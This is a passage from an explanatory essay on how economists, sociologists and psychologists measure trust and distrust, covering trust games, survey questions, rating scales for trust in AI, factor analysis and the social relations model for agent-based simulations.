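This also means someone can refuse to rely on another person without being pessimistic about them. A participant who thinks half of all trustees are honest would expect to gain $1.50 on average by relying on one, but would still refuse if she required a 54 per cent chance that the trustee was honest. An observer who knew only her choice might conclude that she expected to be cheated.

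People may instead dislike giving up control, find it tiresome to judge a stranger, fear misjudging one, or dislike getting money through someone else's kindness. Bohnet and Zeckhauser concede that their data cannot rule out these explanations, but they prefer betrayal aversion because employers in other experiments paid to punish workers who had exploited their trust, which a dislike of losing control would not explain.

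Participants may also have understood the question differently in the trust game than in the lotteries. The most common answer for both lotteries was 29 per cent, which suggests that many people calculated the break-even chance. In the trust game it was 75 per cent. Some participants may have been stating how honest they thought people ought to be, rather than calculating the odds they needed.

### Does sending nothing show distrust?

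An investor who sends nothing may expect the trustee to keep everything. Or she may expect to get back 30 per cent of the tripled money, slightly less than she sent. She may think the trustee is probably honest but fear betrayal, or she may simply want to keep her $10. Investors also can't send less than zero, so someone who strongly distrusts the trustee can only make the same choice as someone who is merely unconvinced.

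Weber, McEvily and Radzevick (2008), in *Who do you distrust and how much does it cost?*, measured distrust by how much people would pay to avoid relying on someone. Participants paid to remove the other person's choice in advance, whereas Perret and colleagues' simulated agents pay to check on a partner after the partner has acted.

Sixty participants in a laboratory in Pittsburgh each played with five passers-by, one from each of five places in the city. In each game, both people had $5, and the passer-by could take any part of the participant's $5. Before learning the outcome, the participant marked which prices from $0 to $5 she would pay to stop the passer-by from taking any money. The experimenters then drew one price at random. If she had agreed to pay it, she kept the rest of her $5 and the passer-by kept his. Otherwise, the passer-by's decision stood.

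A participant who fully trusted the passer-by would pay nothing, and one who was certain he would take everything might pay up to $5. An honest passer-by receives his $5 whether or not the participant pays. This is an improvement on the trust game, in which an investor who refuses to send money denies an honest trustee the chance to gain.

The average price was $2.61. The 300 passers-by were sharply divided in what they did, with 154 taking nothing from the participant and 100 taking all $5. Results also differed by place:

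| Where the passer-by was | Average price to avoid relying on them | Average amount they took | Average gift out of $10 to someone there |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Pittsburgh | $2.75 | $1.89 | $1.64 |
| Carnegie Mellon University | $2.61 | $1.90 | $1.23 |
| Shadyside, an upper-income area | $2.35 | $1.28 | $1.08 |
| Southside, a middle-income area | $2.54 | $1.62 | $1.48 |
| Hill District, a lower-income area | $2.80 | $3.38 | $2.29 |

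Participants could only roughly tell the places apart. They paid the most to avoid relying on people in the Hill District, who took the most, and the least to avoid relying on people in Shadyside, who took the least. But the amount they paid differed by only 45 cents between the two places, while the average loss differed by $2.10. Participants offered more than the average loss in four of the places and less in the Hill District.

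The last column comes from a separate task in which participants divided $10 with another person from the same place, who could not return any of it. They gave the most to people in the Hill District, whom they distrusted most. In a trust game, this generosity would have raised the amount they sent and hidden some of their distrust. The price of avoiding someone is less open to this problem, and it was also unrelated to how much participants would bet on a die roll. The published version, *Whom Do You Distrust and How Much Does it Cost?* (McEvily, Radzevick and Weber, 2012), likewise reports that neither risk aversion nor altruism correlates highly with distrust.

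Weber and colleagues stress that trust depends on whom one is dealing with. In their own data, though, participants also differed widely from one another, with average prices for the five places ranging from $0.51 to $4.68. About three-quarters of the variation in prices was between participants, and only a quarter was between the prices each participant offered for different places. Participants who said they had once benefited from a stranger's generosity paid about 75 cents less. However, participants knew little about the passers-by except where they were, and would probably have distinguished more sharply between their own colleagues.

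The price also does not distinguish distrust from ignorance. Suppose Irene knows nothing about a passer-by and thinks they are equally likely to take any amount from $0 to $5. She expects to lose $2.50, so it is reasonable for her to pay up to $2.50 to avoid the game, which is close to the average price of $2.61. Someone who was sure the passer-by would take exactly half her money would offer the same amount. To identify distrust, researchers would also have to ask participants how likely they thought each amount was.

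### A question about "most people"

Sociologists measure generalised trust with a question that the World Values Survey and the US General Social Survey have used for decades. Respondents say whether they think "most people can be trusted" or "you can't be too careful in dealing with people". Researchers usually report the share who choose the first answer as a country's level of trust.

The two answers are compatible. Someone can believe that most people are honest and still be careful, for example by locking the door, because one dishonest person may be enough to cause serious harm. In Weber and colleagues' experiment, 85 per cent of participants said they rarely or never left their door unlocked. Those who never left it unlocked paid about the same as the other participants to avoid relying on a stranger.

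How careful a person should be depends on the stakes as well as on other people's honesty. In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's choice, the break-even chance was 2/7 because betrayal still left the participant with $8. If betrayal left her with nothing, the break-even chance would rise to 2/3. So someone who thinks half of strangers are honest should accept the original gamble and decline the new one, even though her opinion of strangers is the same in both cases.

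This matters because researchers may read the careful answer as distrust. A person who has lost her savings to a swindler might choose it because she expects others to cheat her, while a person with very little money might choose it because she could not afford a loss. Somebody who has no opinion of strangers might choose it too. Researchers can therefore use the question to count people who do not declare trust, but not to count those who expect strangers to harm them. The European Social Survey uses an eleven-point scale between the same two statements, which allows finer answers, but the lowest point still expresses caution.

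Respondents may also differ in whom they picture when asked about "most people". A villager might think of the people she meets every day, while someone in a large city might think of strangers on a train. Sociologists call the range of people a respondent has in mind the radius of trust. *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?* (Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Christian Welzel, 2011) estimated it for 51 countries in the World Values Survey.

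They used further questions about trust in particular groups. Some were about people close to the respondent, such as family and neighbours, and others were about people of another nationality or religion, or people the respondent was meeting for the first time. If answers about "most people" in a country follow trust in outsiders more closely than trust in familiar people, the radius of trust there is wide.

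In 41 of the 51 countries, "most people" referred mainly to outsiders, so the standard question works fairly well as a measure of trust in strangers. But the radius was wider in rich countries and much narrower in countries with a Confucian tradition. When Delhey, Newton and Welzel adjusted for the radius, some countries' rankings changed a lot. Two countries may therefore have the same share of trusting answers but differ greatly in how their people treat outsiders.

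Robbins has developed scales that are more specific about whom respondents would trust and with what. Respondents see photographs of strangers in the Stranger Face Trust scale and picture a stranger in the Imaginary Stranger Trust scale. In both, they say how far they would trust the stranger in particular matters, such as keeping a secret or repaying a loan. This follows Robbins's definition of trust as a belief about a particular person and a particular matter. The answers are then averaged over several matters to describe trust in strangers generally.

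These scales remove the doubt about who "most people" are and avoid the wording about being careful. But, like Robbins's question about the car mechanic, they do not separate doubts about competence from doubts about motive. A photograph also prompts reactions to a person's age, sex and ethnicity. This is useful for studying prejudice but makes the choice of faces important.

### Distrust of governments

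Surveys of political trust also tend to treat distrust as the low end of trust. Bertsou (2019), in *Rethinking political distrust*, argues that this groups citizens who are unconvinced by a government with those who expect it to harm them. Like the philosophers who call trust and distrust contraries, she thinks a citizen can have neither.

Hardin's formula, in which A trusts B to do X, does not solve the problem. Bertsou points out that saying a citizen "distrusts the government to collect taxes fairly" adds little to saying that she does not trust it to do so. Both statements could apply whether the government is indifferent to her interests or working against them.

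Bertsou defines political distrust as a negative attitude towards a political system, or part of it, that includes an expectation of harmful outcomes. It rests on three kinds of judgement:

| Judgement | Example concerning a tax office |
|---|---|
| Incompetence | It loses forms and miscalculates bills |
| Unethical conduct | Its officials take bribes |
| Conflicting interests | It favours a group to which the citizen does not belong |

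These judgements often occur together. Corruption, for example, breaks moral norms, makes an office work badly and takes money from the public. The relative importance of each judgement also varies. In a divided society, citizens may care most about whose side a government is on, while a scandal draws attention to its ethics. Bertsou cites research showing that opposition supporters distrust the government more, and that this pattern reverses when power changes hands. A change in national political trust could thus partly reflect who won the last election.

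This definition is broader than an expectation of being deliberately misled or harmed, because doubts about competence alone can count as distrust. However, Bertsou expects citizens to distrust a government less if it is only incompetent than if it is also unethical or hostile to their interests. Researchers could test this by asking survey respondents about each of these judgements separately, but not by asking a single question about trust in the government.

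Bertsou also separates distrust from the vigilance that liberal political thinkers recommend. Courts, audits and elections exist because officials might abuse their power, but a citizen who supports these checks need not think that any particular official is dishonest. Checks that work can give citizens a reason to trust the government. She is more worried about citizens who distrust the government despite these checks because they believe either that the checks do not work or that the people in office are untrustworthy anyway.

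A distrusted government can be harder to avoid than a distrusted colleague. Peter can keep the budget away from Ruth, but a citizen must keep dealing with the state unless she emigrates. Bertsou argues that when voters replace one distrusted government after another, they may start to distrust elections as well. Citizens who distrust the state cooperate with it less, which makes governing harder and gives them further reasons for distrust. Bertsou considers distrust a useful warning when it leads people to remove dishonest officials or reform a bad institution, but dangerous when neither happens.

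### Do survey answers predict what people do with money?

*Measuring Trust* (Glaeser et al., 2000) compared Harvard undergraduates' answers to survey questions with their behaviour in the trust game and an "envelope drop". In the envelope drop, the experimenters would leave an envelope containing money, addressed to the participant, in a public place. Each participant stated how much money she would accept instead. Someone who trusted strangers to post the envelope would ask for more.

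Weber and colleagues recount that only two of the twelve survey measures of trust predicted trusting behaviour in either experiment. Answers to the standard question about whether most people can be trusted did not predict how much investors sent, but they did predict how much trustees returned. This suggests that people who say others are trustworthy are more trustworthy themselves. Glaeser and colleagues concluded that "standard survey questions about trust do not appear to measure trust".

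That conclusion assumes that the games measure trust, but the amount an investor sends also reflects generosity and betrayal aversion. Another objection, from Weber and colleagues, is that the questions and the games concerned different people. Some of the Harvard students played the trust game with someone they knew. A student might think that most people are honest but that her acquaintance is not, so her answer about most people would poorly predict how much she sent.

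The two successful questions both concerned strangers. Answers to them predicted how much participants asked for in the envelope drop, where strangers would find the money. In the trust game, they predicted the amount sent, but only when the partner was anonymous. This fits Weber and colleagues' explanation, but Weber and colleagues arrived at it after seeing the results, and two successes out of twelve might be due to chance.

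Weber and colleagues' own experiment is a better test, because the survey questions and the game were about the same passers-by. Participants returned about three to four weeks after the game and rated how far they trusted people in each place. They had offered 23 cents less to avoid relying on a passer-by for each standard deviation higher they rated his trustworthiness in the game. The difference was 10 cents when they rated a general statement that people in that place were trustworthy, and it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers allowed for the passer-by's expected age and social status. Surveys and games agree better when they concern the same person and the same kind of decision. However, even the 23-cent difference is modest compared with the average price of $2.61.

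*A Nation-Wide Laboratory* (Fehr, Fischbacher and colleagues, 2003) combined a trust game with a survey of a broad cross-section of people living in Germany. Survey answers about trust predicted how much investors sent, but not how much trustees returned, which conflicts with the Harvard result. The two samples might differ in many ways, so we can't tell from these studies alone which result is more typical.

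*Understanding Trust* (Sapienza, Toldra-Simats and Zingales, 2013) explained the conflict by dividing trust into a belief and a preference. The belief is how trustworthy the investor thinks others are. The preference covers everything else that affects the amount she sends, including her generosity and her attitudes to risk and betrayal. In an experiment with business students at the University of Chicago, the amount sent depended on both. Answers to the standard question mostly reflected beliefs, while questions about past behaviour, such as lending things to friends, better captured preferences.

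Bohnet and Zeckhauser's choice shows how this can lead to conflicting results between studies. Suppose two people both think that half of trustees are honest. The first will rely on a trustee if the chance of honesty is at least 35 per cent, and the second requires 60 per cent. Both could truthfully give the same answer about whether most people can be trusted, but only the first would give up the safe $10. If people in a population differed mostly in the chance they required, the survey would predict their behaviour badly.

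Now suppose that both demand a 40 per cent chance, but one thinks 30 per cent of trustees are honest and the other thinks 70 per cent are. Their survey answers would probably differ, and so would their choices. The survey should therefore predict choices better where beliefs vary widely, as they are likely to in a cross-section of a country, than among students at one university. Survey answers could be linked to how much people return as trustees if people judge others by themselves, since a student who would return the money may assume that her classmates would too.

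Even with the division into belief and preference, not every question about past behaviour is useful. In Weber and colleagues' experiment, people who more often lent money to friends offered, if anything, slightly more to avoid relying on a stranger. Someone may lend freely to friends because she knows them well, yet be no more willing than anyone else to trust a stranger with her money.

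## How psychologists measure trust and distrust, and whether they are one scale or two

Psychologists usually measure trust by having people rate a series of statements, known as items, and averaging the ratings into a score, rather than by asking a single question. Separate sets of items can distinguish Nadia, who thinks Ruth is bad with figures, from Peter, who suspects Ruth's motives. Psychologists can also write one set of items about trust and another about distrust, but they disagree about whether the distrust items measure anything that the trust items do not.

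### Building and checking a rating scale

Psychologists who use a rating scale assume that an attitude they cannot observe directly causes people's answers. Someone who trusts Ruth should tend to agree both that she keeps her promises and that she tells the truth, so answers to those two items should rise and fall together. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding groups of items like these. Researchers treat each group as a sign of one underlying quality, called a factor. In exploratory factor analysis they derive the groups from the data, while in confirmatory factor analysis they propose the groups first and then calculate how well they fit the data.

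*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) began with 14 items about competence, transparency, benevolence, integrity and responsiveness to feelings. Based on the answers of 455 people, the items fell into only three groups. Both integrity items and two of the three benevolence items grouped with the competence items, so the researchers dropped all four. The remaining ten covered competence, transparency and a warmer, more personal quality. These respondents apparently did not separate an AI system's integrity from how well it works, although two items are limited evidence for this.

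Researchers also check a scale's reliability, which here means how consistently people answer its items. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For k items with similar spreads and an average correlation of r, it is:

alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Five items with an average correlation of 0.6 have an alpha of 0.88, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.80 good. But a high alpha does not show that a scale measures only one thing. A scale with six items about trust and six about football, with correlations of 0.6 within each set and zero between them, would have an average correlation of 0.27 and an alpha of 0.82.

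### From a general outlook to a particular person

Early scales measured trust as a lasting trait. Julian Rotter (1967) defined it as a general expectation, learned from experience, that one can rely on what other people say and promise. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Healthy distrust in AI systems* that Rotter was interested in a stable outlook, not in how trust arises in a specific situation. A trait score might help predict how Irene will treat Ruth on their first day together, but not what she will think of Ruth after a month.

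On scales that follow Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, respondents rate a particular trustee's ability, benevolence and integrity. These ratings describe how trustworthy the trustee seems, which is not quite the same as the respondent's willingness to depend on them. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, criticize some questionnaires for measuring perceived trustworthiness and calling it trust.

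People's answers do not always separate the three qualities. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) used an eleven-item scale based on the Mayer model. It rejected a three-factor version for one with two factors, competence and a "human-like trust" that combines benevolence with integrity (alphas 0.95 and 0.94). This scale would still distinguish Nadia from Peter, because doubts about skill and doubts about motive affect different scores. Chinese respondents, however, grouped integrity with competence, which would make the distinction harder.

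Neither of these scales has a separate factor for distrust. *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development* (Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie, 2006) contrasts two ways of including it. Researchers who see trust and distrust as one dimension use items that run from distrust to high trust. Those who see them as two dimensions use separate items for trust and distrust, each running from low to high. On the two-dimensional view, Irene's trust in Ruth and her distrust of Ruth both start low. Supporters of a single dimension disagree about how much people trust a stranger at first. Some propose zero, and others a moderate or high level.

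### The case for two dimensions

Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998), in *Trust and distrust: New relationships and realities*, defined trust as confident positive expectations of another person's conduct, and distrust as confident negative ones. Since each can be high or low, there are four combinations:

| | Low distrust | High distrust |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | Confidence, and few reasons for suspicion | Reliance in some matters, wariness in others |
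| **Low trust** | No firm expectations, as with a new acquaintance | Scepticism, and reluctance to depend on the person |

They suggested that high trust with high distrust might be the most common combination in workplaces, because colleagues deal with each other on many matters and have both good and bad experiences.

Their argument also relies on emotions. High trust brings hope, faith and confidence, while low trust is the absence of these and makes people passive or hesitant. High distrust brings fear, scepticism and cynicism, and makes people watchful, so a person can lose hope without becoming afraid. Luhmann had earlier described trust as calm and distrust as more emotionally charged, and McKnight and Chervany later used this contrast to argue that the two are separate. Their example of trust and distrust coexisting was the wartime cooperation between Roosevelt and Stalin.

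Dimoka (2010), in *What Does the Brain Tell Us About Trust and Distrust?*, used brain scans to look for differences between trust and distrust. Participants saw profiles of four online sellers, each designed to produce a different combination of high or low trust and high or low distrust. Dimoka compared their brain activity with their questionnaire answers and with how much extra the sellers could charge. Trust was associated with activity in areas linked to reward, prediction and uncertainty, and distrust with activity in areas linked to intense emotion and fear of loss.

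This supports the claim about emotions better than the claim about dimensions. Different brain areas could respond to the two ends of one attitude, just as human skin has separate receptors for warmth and cold even though temperature is a single scale. The profile that combined high trust with high distrust is more relevant, but Dimoka constructed it for the experiment, so it does not show how often people feel both about someone they know.

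### The case for one, and a test with cards

Schoorman, Mayer and Davis replied in 2007 that they could find "no credible evidence" for a separate concept of distrust. They argued that people seem to mix trust and distrust because trust depends on the task. Someone may trust a colleague to do excellent research but keep him away from senior executives because he presents badly. These are two judgements about two tasks, and both can lie on the same scale. Schoorman and his colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could sustain both general trust and general distrust of the same person.

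They also objected that McKnight and Chervany's models of trust and distrust were identical apart from the labels, with "faith in humanity" in one and "suspicion of humanity" in the other. The same objection could be made to *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), which calls distrust qualitatively distinct from trust and classifies Reddit posts about AI by six dimensions of trust and seven of distrust. Six of the distrust dimensions are the opposites of the trust dimensions, such as incompetence for competence and malevolence for benevolence. The seventh, deception, overlaps with dishonesty.

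Saunders, Dietz and Thornhill (2014), in *Trust and distrust: Polar opposites, or independent but co-existing?*, tested how often people report both trust and distrust. They studied employees of two English local councils that were reorganising. One council had managed the change well and avoided compulsory redundancies, and the other had not. Each employee sorted 49 cards, each naming a feeling, by how strongly they felt it about the change (not at all, to some extent, strongly or most strongly). The cards included "trusting" and "distrustful", but the researchers did not mention trust beforehand. They then interviewed each employee for about an hour about the choices.

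The researchers left out eight people who had more than one person or group in mind, because trusting one manager and distrusting another is not a mixed attitude to either. That left 56:

| Feelings reported | Employees |
|---|---|
| Strong trust, no distrust | 10 |
| Some trust, no distrust | 16 |
| Neither | 11 |
| Some distrust, no trust | 11 |
| Strong distrust, no trust | 7 |
| Some of both | 1 |

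If trust and distrust were unrelated, about nine employees would have reported both. Only one did. She was a manager who approved of how the council had handled redundancies but thought it was withholding information, so even she may have been judging two separate matters.

The eleven who felt neither trust nor distrust count against Schoorman, Mayer and Davis's view that a lack of trust is the same as distrust. Saunders and colleagues conclude that trust and distrust are separate but rarely occur together. However, the table also fits a model in which trust and distrust are the two ends of a single line with a neutral stretch in the middle, so people can feel neither but not both. *Revisiting the Foundations of Organizational Distrust* (Guo, Lumineau and Lewicki, 2017) identifies this as one of three models in earlier research.

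Sorting cards into piles may have hidden some mixed feelings, because a person who has just put "trusting" in one pile may hesitate to add a word that sounds contradictory, such as "distrustful". The interviews suggest that people mixed the other cards more. Nine of the ten employees with strong trust also felt "vigilant", which Lewicki, McAllister and Bies had listed as a sign of distrust. One said, "I do trust, but I hold a little back just to make sure." Five of the eleven who felt some distrust were also hopeful. Vigilance is therefore a poor sign of distrust. This also counts against Perret and colleagues' suggestion to measure trust by how seldom people check on a partner.

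### How wording can create a second factor

Questionnaire answers often split into two factors where the card sort showed little overlap, but the wording of the items might cause the split. Researchers often mix positive items, such as "The AI system is reliable", with negative ones, such as "The AI system is unreliable". Before averaging, they reverse the answers to the negative items, so that a 2 on a seven-point scale becomes a 6. This works only if people who agree with one statement disagree equally with its opposite.

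People who agree with a positively worded statement often don't disagree with its negative counterpart. *Distrust in (X)AI* lists several reasons. Some people stop reading carefully and give every item the same answer. Others understand the negative word differently from the researcher, and people with no strong opinion may mildly agree with both statements. Carelessness among just 10 per cent of respondents can be enough to distort the factors. The negative items then form a separate factor, even if everybody's attitude lies on a single scale.

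A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that trust and distrust are exact opposites, but people also differ in how readily they agree with any statement. If t is a person's real trust and a is the tendency to agree, and the two are unrelated, then:

trust score = t + a

distrust score = −t + a

correlation = (variance of a − variance of t) ÷ (variance of a + variance of t)

If everyone had the same tendency to agree, the correlation between the trust and distrust scores would be −1. If the variance of the tendency to agree, a, is 18 per cent of the variance of trust, t, the correlation is about −0.70, and the two scores look like related but separate attitudes.

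The blog post *Trust, mistrust and distrust* describes survey items that political scientists wrote to measure three supposedly different attitudes to government. All the trust items were favourable ("The government has good intentions"), and all the distrust items were unfavourable ("Politicians usually ignore people like me"). The mistrust items were mostly about caution, but one was favourable ("In general, politicians are open about their decisions"). In the factor analysis, this item grouped with the trust items. Its grouping matched its favourable wording rather than the attitude it was supposed to measure, though a single item is weak evidence.

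The positive and negative items of the System Usability Scale, which measures how easy a product is to use, also formed separate factors. The usability researchers Lewis and Sauro recommended treating it as a single scale anyway, because no theory gave a reason to separate the two kinds of item. *Distrust in (X)AI* argues that trust is different because theories do give a reason to separate it from distrust. Those theories justify looking for two dimensions, but they don't make factor analysis any better at finding them.

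### Testing the most popular questionnaire about trust in AI

The questionnaire that researchers use most often to measure trust in AI has seven items about trust and five about distrust. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it in 2000 for automated systems in general. They found correlations between trust and distrust of −0.95 to −0.96 and concluded that the two were opposite ends of one scale. Some later researchers reverse-scored the distrust items and reported one score, while others reported two.

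Scharowski and colleagues tested both methods with 1,485 people in the United States. Each participant watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One system worked properly and the other did not. The faulty chatbot said that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown, and the faulty car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. After each video, participants filled in the questionnaire, which gave 2,970 sets of answers on a scale from 1 to 7:

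| Video | Average trust | Average distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, correct answers | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Chatbot, wrong answers | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Car, driving safely | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Car, apparently not slowing down | 2.06 | 4.95 |

A one-factor model failed all three of the main tests of fit, while a two-factor model failed only one, a measure of misfit called RMSEA. RMSEA fell from 0.157 with one factor to 0.103 with two, still above the 0.06 threshold that Scharowski and colleagues used. Both sets of items were reliable, with alphas of 0.94 for trust and 0.88 for distrust. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report separate scores for trust and distrust and never combine them.

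The correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70, much weaker than Jian and colleagues had found. Much of it came from the difference between good and bad systems, which moved the two scores in opposite directions. The published averages and spreads imply that the correlation among people who had watched the same video was about −0.46. Reverse-scoring the distrust items and averaging them with the trust items would therefore discard real differences between people's answers.

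It is less certain whether those differences reflect two attitudes. Scharowski and colleagues also asked about participants' feelings. Trust had a correlation of 0.41 with positive feelings and −0.32 with negative ones, while distrust had correlations of −0.17 and 0.46. They argue that if distrust were trust reversed, its correlations would be the same size as those for trust, with opposite signs. But a tendency among participants to choose high numbers would strengthen the positive correlations and weaken the negative ones, which is the pattern they found. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the questions could explain the two factors, and say that their study does not settle the number of dimensions.

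Other studies have not settled whether trust and distrust are one scale or two. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) reports a new 22-item, four-factor questionnaire that separates trust from distrust, but items such as "The AI is deceptive" are open to the same objection about wording. In a card sort with 40 people, *Distrust in corporate communications* found support for a separate concept of distrust in organisations, but the terms participants associated with it did not neatly match the items in existing distrust scales. Even if distrust is a separate attitude, those scales may not measure it well.

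In *Trust and Distrust as Artifacts of Language*, Gefen, Fresneda and Larsen (2020) compared questionnaire items without using respondents, so careless answers could not affect the results. They used word associations in psychology textbooks to measure how close the items were in meaning, and could separate distrust from trust statistically. This shows that psychologists write about the two differently, but it cannot show whether one person can feel both towards another.

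### Different causes, and distrust that does some good

Guo and colleagues defend the distinction by arguing that trust and distrust have different causes and effects. Lewicki is one of them, so he is partly defending his own theory. Their clearest example is an experiment by Ou and Sia with two shopping websites. Photography tips on a site that sold cameras should make customers trust the seller, but few people would become suspicious without them. Broken links on the payment pages should make customers suspicious, but working links should do little to build trust. The results supported this division, with basic functions mainly affecting distrust and helpful extras mainly affecting trust.

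Guo and colleagues also cite a study by Huang and Dastmalchian in which people's trust in society rose with education, but their distrust was not significantly related to education. Other studies found that distrust discouraged buying more than trust encouraged it.

The difference in effects is weak evidence that trust and distrust are separate scales, because a single scale can have different effects at different points. Moving from mild to strong suspicion might stop a customer from buying, while moving from high to very high trust might change nothing. The difference in causes is stronger evidence. But broken payment links raise doubts about whether the payment will go through, while photography tips suggest that the seller is helpful, so customers may be judging two different things, as Schoorman, Mayer and Davis would expect.

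If distrust is more than a lack of trust, it might also have benefits of its own. Experiments reviewed by Paaßen and colleagues found that people in a distrustful state of mind considered more alternatives, did better when routine strategies failed, and could be more creative. This state of mind also makes people more likely to reject correct information.

Paaßen and colleagues argue that some distrust of AI is healthy. They imagine a health insurer that uses a computer system to predict customers' illnesses and raises premiums for those at risk. Even if independent agencies have certified the system, a customer has reason to distrust it because the insurer profits from overestimating the risk. They define healthy distrust as a careful or negative stance, partly rational and partly emotional, towards a particular use of AI in its social setting. This definition is broader than expecting to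 be misled or harmed, because it includes a vague sense that something is wrong.

They concede that such distrust could delay useful systems. The distrust also requires some knowledge of the subject, such as a doctor's experience with the disease an AI system is diagnosing, and people must be free to act on their distrust. Someone applying for welfare may have to accept a decision she distrusts.

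Their case for valuing distrust does not depend on measuring it on a separate scale. The insurer's customer may believe the system predicts illness accurately and still expect the company to use the predictions against her. These are judgements about different things, so each could be measured on a single scale running from distrust to trust. But a questionnaire that measured only how much she trusted "the AI" would combine them.

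### An event that raises distrust without lowering trust

To separate the two views, researchers would first have to remove the effect of wording, by writing favourable and unfavourable items for both attitudes:

| | Favourable wording | Unfavourable wording |
|---|---|---|
| **About trust** | Ruth would look after my interests | Ruth would do nothing for my interests |
| **About distrust** | Ruth would never try to cheat me | Ruth would try to cheat me |

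If the items group by row, people distinguish between a lack of help and an intention to harm. If they group by column, the second factor comes from the wording.

The next step would be to measure trust and distrust before and after an event that gives people a reason to expect harm. Suppose some employees moderately trust Ruth with the budget, then learn that she will get a bonus if her own department's share grows. If trust and distrust are one scale, their distrust can rise only if their trust falls. If there are two scales, they might become more wary of Ruth while still expecting just as much help from her.

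The participants must start with some trust to lose. Irene has just arrived and has none, so even on a single scale, news of the bonus could move her from the neutral middle toward distrust, which would raise her distrust without lowering her trust. The items before and after the event must also concern the same matter, or the result could reflect a change of subject.

In Scharowski and colleagues' experiment, trust and distrust scores changed by almost equal amounts in opposite directions. Average trust was 2.57 points lower for the faulty chatbot than for the good one, and distrust was 2.50 points higher. For the car, the differences were 2.04 and 2.05. We would expect this if trust and distrust were one scale, but failures as obvious as a chatbot answering that the sky is brown would probably reduce trust and increase distrust even if they were two. A hidden conflict of interest would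 be a better test.

Behaviour could also provide evidence. Scharowski and colleagues suggest testing whether high distrust better predicts how much people rely on an AI system than low trust does. With balanced wording, researchers could compare people who have the same trust score but different distrust scores. If those with higher distrust scores consistently rely on the system less or check it more often, the distrust score contains information that the trust score lacks. That would be some empirical reason to give simulated agents separate values for trust and distrust.

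## Can measured trust supply a model's numbers?

A questionnaire about one person's trust in Ruth fills one cell of the table that a simulation needs. Filling the whole table for a real group requires every member to rate every other member, which psychologists call a round-robin design. A modeller could easily copy these ratings into a program, but also needs to know why a particular rating is high, because the reason affects how an agent should treat people it has not yet rated.

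### Three ways to reach the same score

Suppose Nadia, Peter, Irene and Ruth have now worked together for a year. Each rates their distrust of the others from 0 to 10:

| Rater | Nadia | Peter | Irene | Ruth | Average given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | – | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4.00 |
| Peter | 6 | – | 5 | 9 | 6.67 |
| Irene | 6 | 1 | – | 5 | 4.00 |
| Ruth | 0 | 1 | 3 | – | 1.33 |
| Average received | 4.00 | 1.33 | 4.00 | 6.67 | 4.00 |

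The table contains three sixes. To explain them, a researcher can use the social relations model, which the psychologist David Kenny helped to develop in the 1980s. Locke (2016), in *Social Relations Model*, explains it with a similar team of four. It splits each rating into parts:

rating = group mean + rater effect + target effect + relationship effect

The rater effect is how much a person tends to distrust everybody, compared with the rest of the group. The target effect is how much everybody tends to distrust that person. The relationship effect is what remains after accounting for these two, and is specific to one person's view of one other person.

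| Rating of 6 | Group mean | Rater effect | Target effect | Relationship effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter's distrust of Nadia | 4 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Nadia's distrust of Ruth | 4 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Irene's distrust of Nadia | 4 | 0 | 0 | +2 |

Peter distrusts people in general, many of Ruth's colleagues distrust her, and Irene distrusts Nadia in particular. If a newcomer joined their office, a modeller should expect Peter to distrust the newcomer and the newcomer to come to distrust Ruth. Irene's rating of Nadia doesn't help predict whether Irene will distrust the newcomer or whether the newcomer will distrust Nadia.

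Peter's average rating is 2.67 above the group mean, but his rater effect is only 2. He does not rate himself, and he happens to be the person the others distrust least, so his three colleagues are a slightly more distrusted set than the whole group. For a group of four, the correction is:

rater effect = 1.125 × average given + 0.375 × average received − 1.5 × group mean

This gives Peter 7.5 + 0.5 − 6 = 2. Swapping the two averages gives his target effect, which is −2.

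These effects describe a pattern without identifying its cause. Ruth's target effect shows that her colleagues broadly agree about her, but they might agree because she has misled all three or because all three heard the same rumour. Prejudice between groups is also easy to overlook. If an office has two equally large groups and each distrusts the other, everybody receives low ratings from one half and high ratings from the other. These nearly cancel in the averages, so the prejudice appears among the relationship effects unless the researcher adds a term for group membership.

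### What a shortcut leaves out

Most modellers have no ratings to start from. In Hassani Mahmooei and Parris (2012), in *Dynamics of effort allocation and evolution of trust*, each agent's starting trust in its partners equals its own attitude to risk, a random number between 0 and 1. This merges two things that experimenters have taken trouble to separate. It also means that an agent begins by trusting all its partners equally, so the starting table contains rater effects and nothing else. Other models leave out different parts:

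| Model | An agent's trust in another | What varies in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Lee | Starts at 0.5 for every pair | Nothing |
| Hassani Mahmooei and Parris | Starts at the agent's own attitude to risk | Rater effects |
| da Gama Batista and colleagues | Equals the other agent's public trustworthiness | Target effects |
| Caticha and colleagues | Starts at an independent random value | Almost entirely relationship effects |

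Each rule is therefore a guess about how real distrust varies, and round-robin ratings could show which guess is closest. If relationship effects were small, a modeller could describe a society of 100 agents with 199 numbers instead of 9,900: a group mean, 99 rater effects and 99 target effects, since the last of each follows from the others.

The nearest evidence suggests that they are not small. *A social relations analysis of team performance ratings* (2007) applied the method to 29 work teams whose members rated themselves and each other. The relationship part accounted for the largest share of the variation, followed by the person rated and then the rater. These were ratings of performance, so the shares for trust may differ. They probably also depend on how well people know each other. In the Pittsburgh experiment with passers-by, which was not a round robin, most of the variation in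 the price of avoiding someone was between participants, who knew little about the other person except that person's location.

Some relationship effects may be predictable. In *The Impact Of Economic And Social Orientation On Trust Within Teams*, Dass and Kumar modelled trust between pairs of team members and found that a match between the two members' economic and social orientations was an important source of trust. A modeller who knew the agents' orientations could calculate part of the relationship effect instead of drawing it at random.

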